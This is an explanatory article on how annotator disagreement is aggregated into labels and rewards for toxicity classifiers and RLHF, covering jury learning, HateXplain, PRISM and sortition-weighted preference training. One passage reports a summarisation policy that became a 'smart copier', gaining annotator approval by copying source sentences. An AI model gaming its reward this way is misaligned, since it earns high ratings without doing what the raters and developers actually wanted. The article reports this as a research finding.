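# Using Aggregated Human Preferences to Steer Classifiers and Reinforcement Learning Agents

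## Where human judgments enter a model, and what happens when people disagree

Developers train machine learning models on human judgments when no formula can specify what the model should do. They ask people, called annotators, whether a comment is toxic or which of two summaries is better, and use the answers as training data. An aggregation rule combines many annotators' judgments into one label, ranking or reward. When annotators disagree, this rule determines whose view the finished model acts on.

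Researchers study whose judgments should count and how much, and whether the trained model follows them. Developers can choose annotators carefully and still get a model that fails to reflect some of their judgments, or one that learns to get high ratings without doing what the annotators wanted.

### Labels and comparisons

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. For example, the comment filter on a news site estimates how likely each new comment is to be toxic, and the site hides comments that score above some threshold. Developers build such filters by supervised learning, which means showing the model many examples with the right answer for each. As *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes, the developer usually pays several annotators to label each comment and takes the majority's label as the right answer, or "ground truth". Training adjusts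 the model until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible, and the developer then tests it on labelled comments it has not seen.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which the model produces something, such as a summary of a long post. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary and writes one by sampling from those probabilities. Each summary receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training shifts probability towards summaries with higher rewards.

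Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so the reward has to come from people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed annotators pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. They trained a separate reward model to predict the annotators' choices, then trained the policy, the model that writes the summaries, to score well on the reward model.

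Both procedures aggregate people's judgments, usually without anyone having decided how. The filter's labels are settled by majority vote. Gordon and colleagues point out that keeping every annotator's label separate does not remove the majority's advantage, because a model that minimises its average error still does best by predicting the largest group's label. The summary writer's reward model pools everyone's comparisons as though one person had made them. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that this in effect assumes a single shared preference, with disagreement as random variation around it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation published from 2020 to 2025 and criticises researchers across the field for likewise treating disagreement as noise and removing it by majority vote or statistical inference. Stanford HAI's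 *Who Decides?* (2022) calls the annotators behind a comment filter an "implicit jury", which the moderators who rely on the filter rarely had any part in choosing.

### Ten annotators and one comment

Suppose ten annotators rate a comment about a religious minority. Six call it harmless. The other four, who are the only annotators from that minority, call it toxic.

Under majority vote, the training data label the comment "harmless", just as they would if everyone had agreed it was. A developer who records the share of votes instead gets "40% toxic". This shows that people disagreed but not who disagreed or why, and whoever designs a filter needs to know both. The figure would be the same if the four who voted "toxic" had nothing in common, or if they had all misread the comment. Gordon and colleagues raise this objection to models that predict only a distribution of votes. The site also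 still has to decide whether to hide the comment, and with a 50% cut-off it leaves it up.

Alternatively, the developer can choose a jury by specifying how many seats go to annotators with each set of characteristics. Jury learning does this with a model that predicts how each annotator would judge comments they never saw. If members of the minority hold three of five seats, the verdict is "toxic" by three votes to two. If they hold two of five, which matches their share of the original ten annotators, the verdict is "harmless" by the same margin, even though no annotator's judgment has changed.

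In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of a targeted group are typically well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, because they bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience. This argument supports giving the four the extra seat, but Fleisig and colleagues grant that only some disagreement comes from people who are better informed or more affected. The example is also simplified, because all four members of the group agree. Members of real groups disagree with each other, which is why Gordon and colleagues model individual annotators and not groups.

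### Separating slips from differences of view

The argument for majority vote is that it cancels mistakes. If nine people out of ten see a cat in a photograph, the tenth probably clicked the wrong button. The same reasoning holds for labeling toxic comments only to the extent that people would agree if they all answered attentively.

*Perspective*, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only 50% of participants agreed with it about content it had rated 90% likely to be toxic.

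Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, worked out a way to subtract the slips. They used a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each with labels from four to ten annotators, in which some annotators had rated the same comment more than once. An annotator who gives two different answers to the same question has departed from their usual answer at least once. If an annotator slips with probability *p*, two answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In one band of contested comments the answers differed 29.1% of the time, which puts *p* at about 0.176. When a share *q* of annotators choose one of two labels, the estimated share who would choose it on a slip-free day is

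(*q* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

With that slip rate, the correction reduces the share who called the comment toxic in the example above from 40% to about 35%. (Gordon and colleagues report 54% and 28% for their own six-to-four split, with the rest set aside as slips, but their formula gives 65% and 35%.)

They then asked how well a classifier could possibly do if each annotator's settled opinion counted as a right answer. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The best published model for the Jigsaw task scored 0.95 against majority labels, but 0.73 against individual annotators' settled opinions.

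The jury learning paper cites this result as a drop in classifier performance from 0.95 to 0.73 once non-majority labels count, but the two scores come from different classifiers. A real model scored 0.95, while 0.73 is a ceiling, the score of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority's label correctly. Gordon and colleagues also scored one popular model first against majority labels and then with non-majority labels counted, and it fell from 0.973 to 0.726. That is almost at the ceiling, so predicting the majority better would have barely improved its score. The hypothetical classifier also caught only 49% of the individual "toxic" opinions, because the rest came from people whom the majority had outvoted.

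The ceiling depends on how noise is estimated. It is 0.70 if every disagreement counts as real and 0.81 under a method that infers slips from patterns across annotators, both well below 0.95. The effect also varies by task, as one would expect if differences of view caused it. A perfect predictor of the majority would match 99.7% of settled opinions about which sense of a word a sentence uses and 91.1% about what a small image shows, but only 79.5% about adult content and 62.6% about the credibility of articles. The credibility figure is based on just 50 articles.

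Annotators' backgrounds also help predict their ratings, which would not happen if disagreement came only from random slips. Fleisig and colleagues trained one model to predict offensiveness ratings from the text alone and another that also used the annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey about their online life. The added information reduced the average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A good part of the disagreement therefore reflects lasting differences between annotators.

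### The line between offensive and hateful

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) examines where annotators disagreed in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the training portion, 48.7% of posts lacked a unanimous label. The test portion had 950 disputed posts, and on 405 of them (42.6%) annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Disagreement was most common on posts that the majority labelled offensive, at 67.9%, compared with 35.5% on posts that the majority labelled normal.

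Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers, all built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels and the second from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate predictor for each of 106 annotators and averaged their outputs to reach a decision.

| | Majority labels | Vote shares | One predictor per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
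| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean confidence when wrong at the hateful/offensive line | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

All three had an overall accuracy of 69%, so a developer who looked only at that number would have seen no difference between them and no sign of a problem. The confidence figures are probably the most useful in practice. The classifier trained on majority labels gave fairly high confidence to its wrong answers on contested posts, because its training data didn't mark which posts were contested.

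Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, and on a post with a two-to-one split, one changed vote in the majority would change that label. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore reflects how poor a target the majority label is on such posts, more than how badly a classifier treats the dissenters.

HateXplain includes the words that each annotator highlighted as the reason for their label, which helps test whether disagreements came from carelessness. Among pairs who chose different labels at the hateful/offensive line, 58.2% had an overlap above one half (words highlighted by both, divided by words highlighted by either), and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have read the post the same way but used different thresholds for calling it hateful. However, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, each post had only three annotators, so a two-to-one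 split may still be one person's misreading. The dataset also has no demographic information that could link a strict or lenient threshold to an annotator's background. Their results cover only one boundary in one dataset with one family of models.

They conclude from the failure of all three classifiers that the remedy must come earlier, in the design of the annotation. This goes further than their evidence, because the study did not test jury learning, and its per-annotator classifier averaged 106 predictors at the end, which can hide minority views that the separate predictors had learned. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 40 datasets in 18 languages, with hate speech among the tasks. Grouping annotators who tend to agree, and modelling each group, improved on both majority vote and separate models of individuals. HateXplain does show that a developer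 can collect and model every annotator's judgments and still lose the dissenting views when combining the predictions.

### Disagreement over comparisons

People also disagree when they compare outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one reader who wants a detailed answer and another who finds it too wordy, and neither is making a mistake. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of four outputs themselves and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On summaries, they agreed with their hired annotators 46% of the time.

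Stiennon and colleagues did better with pairs of summaries, where guessing would give 50% agreement. Annotators matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and researchers matched each other 73% of the time. But the researchers had trained the annotators to agree with them, through detailed instructions and regular feedback. The high agreement is therefore good evidence that annotators applied the researchers' standard, but little evidence that other readers share it.

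Sometimes several answers deserve approval. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a person might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, so a rule that keeps one winner would discard an answer that most judges accepted. Evidence for distinct cultural readings has to come from the participants' written reasons, because chance could produce a similar percentage. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgment were independent with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have at least two majority-approved responses.

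Annotators can also disagree when they have no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, and answer differently when asked again months later. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy on human judgments.) When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They add that consistent annotators may disagree because they understand the question differently. For example, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Giving such annotators separate weight would be the wrong fix, since a clearer question might lead them to agree.

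Even annotators with settled views can reward something that the developer did not want. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation model on 60,000 human judgments and got what they call a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred its output to summaries written by people, though not to the first three sentences of the text. The instructions required them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some annotators may have looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues warn that having the same annotators grade the finished policy would not expose the problem, because a good grade shows only that the policy has fitted their judgments.

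## Deciding whom to ask and what to ask them

Ziegler and colleagues' model became a smart copier partly because of what they had told their annotators to penalise. Before training starts, a developer also chooses what form the answers take, who gives them, and what to record about those people. Mistakes in these choices are hard to repair afterwards because the later steps use only these answers.

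### Scores or choices

At first, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to score each output from 1 to 10. In principle, a score holds more information than a choice between outputs, since scoring one summary 9 and another 3 shows how much better the first one is. But two good annotators would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert the scores before combining them. Annotators also shifted their standards during training as the policy's outputs changed. And when most scores were 7 or 8, an annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, such as always answering 7.

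The researchers switched to asking annotators for the best of four outputs. Annotators don't have to keep a scale in mind to do this, and they can judge four summaries of a long post after reading it once. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

Agreement was still low. The researchers measured it by sending 5% of the questions to five annotators each, and two authors later answered a sample of 100 of these questions. One task was to pick the happiest continuation of a fiction passage, and the other was to pick the best summary of a Reddit post.

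| Who agreed on the best of four | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| An author and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

Ziegler and colleagues report in their main text that authors agreed with annotators 38% and 46% of the time. Their appendix, which has the full breakdown with margins of error, gives those rates for pairs of annotators. The authors therefore matched their hired annotators on only 38% of summaries, not 46%.

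On summaries, annotators agreed with each other more than with the authors. A shared shortcut, such as checking for copied text, would explain this, but the author–annotator figure has a margin of five points, so the gap could be chance. Even the authors' agreement with each other was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Ziegler and colleagues suspect the problem is the question itself, because every summary has some defect and people weigh defects differently. They suggest asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

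Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected scores rather than rankings. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on their earlier numbers. The researchers wanted to know how strongly people preferred one response to another, and they point out that a developer can turn scores into rankings but not rankings into scores. They concede that scores are noisier and harder to compare between people.

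Ziegler and colleagues had a standard in mind and needed to check annotators against it, whereas Kirk and colleagues were looking for differences between people, so they gave no guidelines about what a good response was. A developer who uses Kirk and colleagues' data can avoid most of the problems caused by people using the rating scale differently by comparing each person's scores only with that person's other scores for the same message.

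### What "better" leaves out

Scores and choices both place outputs on a single scale from worse to better. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five separate qualities. Among the responses they rated emotionally aware, participants also rated 20.8% toxic and 33.5% stereotyped. Someone choosing the better of two such responses must weigh one quality against another, and the data record only the final choice.

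Forcing people to choose one response also hides cases in which several are acceptable, so Chua and colleagues let their Malaysian participants accept as many as they liked. The researchers took topics from local forums, social media and podcasts, and had language models write the responses. The study recorded 321 judgments across 107 prompts, each made by one person on one prompt. Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of these (70%), exactly one in 90, and none in 6.

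One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three people who judged it accepted a response with practical advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career. If they had been asked which response was best, their answers could have failed to distinguish the second response from one that all three found unacceptable.

Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner also distorts which responses seem popular. With one winner per prompt, the first-listed response won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14, yet a majority accepted them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. Ties may explain some of this distortion. The first response led the second by only 21 wins, and on 44 prompts no single response had the most support, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie. A stricter test gives modest support at best. All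 three participants accepted at least two of the same responses on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% if they had judged independently at the study's overall acceptance rate.

People still differ in how strict they are when they answer yes-or-no questions. The strictest participant accepted an average of 1.33 responses per prompt, and the most lenient accepted 2.69.

### How much the choice of people matters

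Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting small groups choose a language model for everyone. They drew the groups at random from their US and UK samples, which roughly matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. They took each group's highest-rated model as its choice, then checked how the wider sample had rated that model.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. In the US sample, groups of men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that the population rated, on average, at least as highly as those chosen by representative groups, but these models left non-white participants worse off. No group could have given most people their favourite model, because even the most popular of the four on offer had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite.

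The topic of conversation also affected how models ranked. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could ask about anything.

Developers also narrow the pool of annotators when they check quality. The company that hired annotators for Ziegler and colleagues included test questions whose answers several trusted annotators had agreed on, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This catches careless annotators, but it can also remove careful ones who understand the task differently from the trusted annotators.

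### Drawing annotators by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery over panels that meet demographic quotas. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply sortition to annotators and call the method Democratic Preference Optimization. They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each quota covers only one trait, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and older people but no older women.

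Many lotteries can satisfy the same quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm picks the one that makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. People with the same traits get the same chance.

Sana and colleagues then train in two ways. Hard Panel draws one panel and uses only its members' comparisons. Soft Panel keeps everyone's comparisons but weights each person by their chance of being drawn for a panel. Both first average over each person's comparisons, so making more comparisons doesn't give someone more weight.

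Suppose ten annotators compare a formal answer with a chatty one. Eight are under 50 and two are over 50, while the population the model will serve is split evenly between the two age groups. Six of the younger annotators prefer the chatty answer, while the other two and both older annotators prefer the formal one. If everyone counts equally, the chatty answer wins six to four.

A panel of four needs two people from each age group, so each younger annotator has a 2/8 = 0.25 chance of being picked, and each older one is certain to be picked. Weighting the votes by these chances gives the formal answer 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 and the chatty one 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the formal answer wins with 62.5% of the weight. The vote of a single panel depends on which two younger annotators the lottery picks. The formal answer gets two, three or four of the four votes, with probabilities 15/28, 12/28 and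 1/28. The average is 2.5 votes, or 62.5%.

The general proof works the same way. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model favours outputs that annotators rejected. Let *L*ᵢ be the average loss on annotator *i*'s comparisons, *π*ᵢ that person's chance of selection, and *k* the panel size. The Hard Panel loss is the sum of *L*ᵢ over the panel's members, divided by *k*. Since annotator *i* is on the panel with probability *π*ᵢ, its expected value over all possible panels is

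(1/*k*) Σ *π*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, summed over everyone in the pool.

Every panel has *k* members, so the chances add up to *k*, and the expression is exactly the weighted average that Soft Panel minimises. The proof concerns the loss of one given model, so it does not imply that training on a single panel produces the same model as training on the weighted pool.

Weighting also has a drawback, because each of the two older annotators in the example counts four times as much as a younger one, and so do any quirks they have.

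### Testing the lottery

Sana and colleagues used PRISM and counted one response as preferred to another whenever the same person had scored it higher in the same turn, even by one point. The largest panel that could meet their quotas had 145 members. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to fit comparisons without a separate reward model.

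The test used 75 principles that a broadly representative group of Americans had drawn up in another project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked five models' answers to each question five times. A model earned four points for first place and none for last. The results for the largest size follow. The repetition figures are the length of training divided by the size of each dataset.

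| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Times the model saw each | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three sizes. At the largest, the judge preferred Hard Panel's answer to the unweighted model's 61.8% of the time, and Soft Panel's 52.0% of the time.

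Sana and colleagues attribute the models' order to the panels' representativeness, but the order also matches how often each model saw its data. Because the smaller datasets had changed the models more, they retrained those models for fewer steps until the changes were equal in size, and the order held. Even then, the Hard Panel model saw each comparison about twelve times. A model trained in the same way on data from a randomly chosen panel of 145 would show whether the quotas made the difference, but none of the five conditions used such a panel.

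Comparing Soft Panel with the unweighted model is the cleaner test, since both saw the same comparisons equally often. Soft Panel's gain is small, and some of it may come from giving each person equal weight, which the unweighted model did not do. The researchers also drew only one panel, and only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US group, so it matched American demographics with mostly non-American opinions. The experiment shows that developers can use sortition with existing data, but it is weak evidence that sortition caused the better scores.

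### Different ratings, different models

Ali and colleagues studied the effect of annotators' traits more directly by training separate models on the ratings of different groups. They used equal numbers of ratings from each group, repeated the training on seven models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. On a sample of 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.

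The groups rated responses differently, but the gaps are smaller than the headline percentages make them look, because those percentages are differences in odds. Men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women, which means that if a woman has a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, an otherwise similar man has a chance of about 45%. In the same way, Black participants' "44% higher" ratings for emotional awareness mean a 59% chance where a White participant has 50%, and conservatives' 27% means a 56% chance where a liberal has 50%.

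Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants', even though conservatives and Black participants had given the higher ratings. Training may change the model less when annotators already find a response considerate. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness, so they do not show that any group would consider the model trained on its ratings worse. Agreement on toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

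The treatment of disagreement made a bigger difference. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model. Averaging the ratings for each response lowered it by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, taking the first person's rating by 0.146, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The unanimous condition is a poor test of this, because participants disagreed about some 85% of responses and the model had only around 260 left to learn from. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, although it turns one "strongly agree" and one "strongly disagree" into a "neutral" that nobody chose. Majority vote may therefore have done worse more because it discards strength of opinion than because it discards dissent.

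Strength of opinion also seems to explain the result on rating scales. Five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. Everyone answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards, dropping neutral answers from the two-point version. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding detail from existing answers, and people might answer differently if they were asked a yes-or-no question from the start.

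### What to record about annotators

PRISM gives each participant a pseudonymous identifier, a code that links all of one person's ratings without giving a name. Sana and colleagues needed such codes to weight each person equally, and modeling individual annotators also requires them. Setting quotas or choosing juries by background requires data on annotators' traits as well. HateXplain has identifiers but no traits, so a developer can predict how each of its annotators would vote but cannot reserve jury seats for members of the group that a post attacks. The toxicity dataset used for jury learning has both.

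These links also put privacy at risk. PRISM's participants gave their religion, ethnicity, marital status and employment, and then discussed subjects such as abortion. Someone who knows a participant might recognise them from this combination, even without a name. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to give identifying details, checked the text for them, and forbade users of the dataset to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. The risk is greater in small studies. Chua and colleagues had 20 participants, with only one person in some of the older age bands, and kept registration details apart from the research data.

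Participants can protect themselves by declining to answer, and PRISM offered "Prefer not to say" for every demographic question. These refusals weaken the quotas, because Sana and colleagues could not set a target for people who chose that option. A developer who plans only to model individuals can record participant codes without asking about traits. A developer who may later want quotas or juries has to ask about traits at the start, ideally in broad categories.

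| Choice | What it permits later | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each output | Training a classifier; keeping several acceptable answers | Any order among the accepted answers |
| A score for each output | Comparisons within one person's answers; strength of preference | A scale that means the same for everyone |
| The best of several outputs | Training a reward model without converting scores | The difference between a good loser and a bad one |
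| Several annotators per item | Measuring disagreement; choosing the aggregation rule afterwards | Coverage of more items for the same money |
| A code for each annotator | Models of individuals; equal weight per person | Some privacy |
| Annotators' traits | Quotas, reweighting, juries chosen by background | More privacy |

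## Training a classifier to predict each annotator

Jury learning computes its verdict from predictions of how each juror would rate a comment, so any error in those predictions carries over to the verdict. Gordon and colleagues used a single model to predict the ratings of all annotators.

### Twenty ratings per person

The data came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, which had checked Perspective's scores against people's own opinions. The dataset has 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators also gave their gender, race, education, age and political affiliation, and said whether they had children and whether religion mattered to them. If ratings of 1 or more count as "toxic", annotators disagree 35.9% of the time.

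Every annotator rated at least 20 comments. The average works out to about 31, but Gordon and colleagues report that only a small fraction rated more than 20, so the typical annotator rated 20.

That is too little to train a separate classifier for each person, or even a separate final layer on top of a shared one. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried separate final layers on part of the same dataset. They measured F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the comments an annotator called toxic and raises few false alarms. Separate layers scored 0.543 out of 1, while models with one shared final layer, which also used annotators' traits, scored 0.616 to 0.645. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) includes jury learning among the methods that avoid this problem by representing each annotator as a short list of numbers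 inside one shared model. Such models can cover thousands of people with few labels each.

### A recommender system for comments

Gordon and colleagues based their design on recommender systems. A film service predicts what a customer will think of a film partly from the ratings of people with similar taste. It cannot use this method for a film that nobody has rated, a problem known as a cold start. In comment moderation, every comment is a cold start because the filter has to classify it before anyone has rated it. The model can only compare the new comment with ones that the annotator rated in the past.

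It does this with three kinds of embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, and training adjusts the numbers so that similar things get similar lists.

- The text embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. It lets the model treat a new comment like the old ones it resembles.
- The group embeddings stand for traits such as "woman" or "conservative". Everyone with a trait contributes to its embedding, which helps when each person has given few ratings.
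- The annotator embedding stands for one person, and captures how that person differs from the groups they belong to.

The model joins these lists end to end and passes them to a Deep and Cross Network, a design from recommender systems. Its purpose is easiest to see from what simple addition would miss. A model that only added up the effects of comment and annotator could learn that someone is half a point stricter than average, but it would apply that half point to every comment. It could not learn that the same person tolerates swearing and objects strongly to jokes about religion. For that, features of the comment have to multiply features of the person. A cross layer does this by computing

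*x*′ = *x*₀ ⊙ (*Wx* + *b*) + *x*,

where *x*₀ is the original joined list, *x* is the output of the previous layer, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies the entries in matching positions. Three such layers can represent combinations of several features, such as religion in the comment, a religious annotator and that annotator's own habits. Three ordinary neural network layers pick up patterns that the cross layers miss, and a last layer outputs one number, the predicted rating.

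Gordon and colleagues first trained BERTweet alone on Jigsaw's large toxicity dataset. They then trained all the parts together for two epochs, or passes through the data, before freezing the language model and training the rest for eight more. Language models of this type start to memorise their training data after a few epochs, whereas the new parts began as random numbers and needed more training. All the training ran on one graphics card.

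The training minimised squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. When an annotator could plausibly answer either 0 or 4, the prediction with the lowest expected error is somewhere in between.

### What the accuracy tests show

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments it had not seen, with 24,545 ratings. They measured mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. For comparison, they trained BERTweet in the usual way, to give one prediction per comment for everybody.

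| Annotators | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

They also trained a version without annotator embeddings, which used only each annotator's traits to represent them. Its error was 0.81, so traits account for 0.09 points of the improvement and the embeddings for a further 0.20.

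The standard classifier performed worst for Black annotators, 0.29 points worse than for Asian annotators. Jury learning cut that gap to 0.03. The group figures need some caution because the paper counts 6,077 men and 6,985 women, together more than its total of 11,262 test annotators. Some people may have filled in the survey more than once and answered differently.

An error of 0.61 is still large on this scale, enough to turn a "slightly toxic" rating into "not toxic" when the cut-off is 1.

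It is also hard to tell what the model learned about each person. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each annotator, up for strict people and down for lenient ones, made a standard classifier much more accurate. They did not include such a model in their comparison, so some of the 0.20 points may come from learning how strict each annotator is rather than which comments they object to. This matters a good deal for a jury, because a strict juror and a juror with a particular concern will vote differently on most comments.

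The standard classifier may also have been a weak baseline. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) used the same dataset and got an error of 0.75 from the text alone, with a newer text embedding from OpenAI. If its test comments were about as hard to predict, a better embedding closes about half the gap between 0.90 and 0.61 without any information about the annotator. The paper's best model, which added annotators' traits, past ratings and survey answers, also reached 0.61.

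### Ten-person juries

A jury's verdict depends on an average, so Gordon and colleagues also tested the model's averages on 550 comments that ten annotators had rated. They compared the average of the ten actual ratings with the average of the model's predictions for the same ten people, and the two typically differed by 0.27. The standard classifier's error was 0.41 "over aggregate test labels".

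Gordon and colleagues never state whether those labels belong to the same 550 comments, but they imply that they do by attributing the gap to "these examples" having only ten annotators each. If the 0.41 came from the whole test set, where comments had about five annotators, the comparison would be unfair, because an average of five ratings is noisier than an average of ten and any model will predict it less accurately.

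By a rough calculation, the number of annotators could account for up to 0.06 of the 0.14-point advantage, so jury learning would probably still be ahead with juries of five. If the model's errors about different people were independent, averaging ten of them would reduce the error from 0.61 to about 0.19. The actual figure of 0.27 suggests that about a tenth of the error (measured as variance) is common to all ten, as happens when the model misreads the comment itself. If that proportion held, juries of five would have an error of about 0.33, which is 0.06 higher than for juries of ten. Drawing different jurors does not remove the common part of the error.

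### New comments, familiar people

In all of these tests, the model predicted how annotators would rate new comments after learning from their other ratings. That suits jury learning, which selects jurors only from the dataset's annotators, but the tests didn't measure how well the model would predict the ratings of someone who has never rated anything.

The 24,545 ratings are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Pandita, Welty and colleagues point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) that annotators rated this dataset in batches of 20 comments, so one unusual person affects 20 ratings at once. They simulated two models, one with 30% of its answers scrambled, and counted how many ratings a statistical test needed to tell them apart by accuracy. 500 ratings seemed to be enough when they ignored who gave each one, but the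 test needed 2,500 when they kept the batches together. Such a correction might remove the difference between 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators, but the fall from 0.90 to 0.61 is too large to disappear.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, did include new people. Their model, DEM-MoE, starts from the same three kinds of embedding but replaces the Deep and Cross Network with a mixture of experts, a set of small networks of which only a few work on any one prediction. A gate gives each expert *j* a weight *p*ⱼ, based on the joined embeddings *x*, and keeps the two or three experts with the highest weights. The output is their weighted sum,

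*h* = Σ *p*ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*),

where *f*ⱼ(*x*) is what expert *j* produces, and a final step turns *h* into a rating. Extra terms in the training loss push the gate to send different groups to different experts, on the assumption that people with similar backgrounds often judge in similar ways.

Xu and colleagues compared the model with jury learning and four others on five datasets. It had the lowest error on toxicity in every demographic group. It also did well on offensive comments and on ratings of how doctors talk to patients, but it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on the safety of chatbot answers, where annotators' traits predicted little. Jury learning often came second but did much worse on toxicity, the task Gordon and colleagues had built it for.

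Two features of the experiment may explain that odd result. Xu and colleagues' version of jury learning had only 0.49 million trainable parameters, against 395 million when they fine-tuned the text model. That suggests they kept the text model frozen throughout, whereas Gordon and colleagues trained theirs together with the other components for two epochs. The overlap between training and test annotators was also just 40% on toxicity, compared with 85% to 92% on the other datasets. Jury learning gets most of its advantage from modelling individual annotators, and here it probably had to predict labels for many who were not in its training data.

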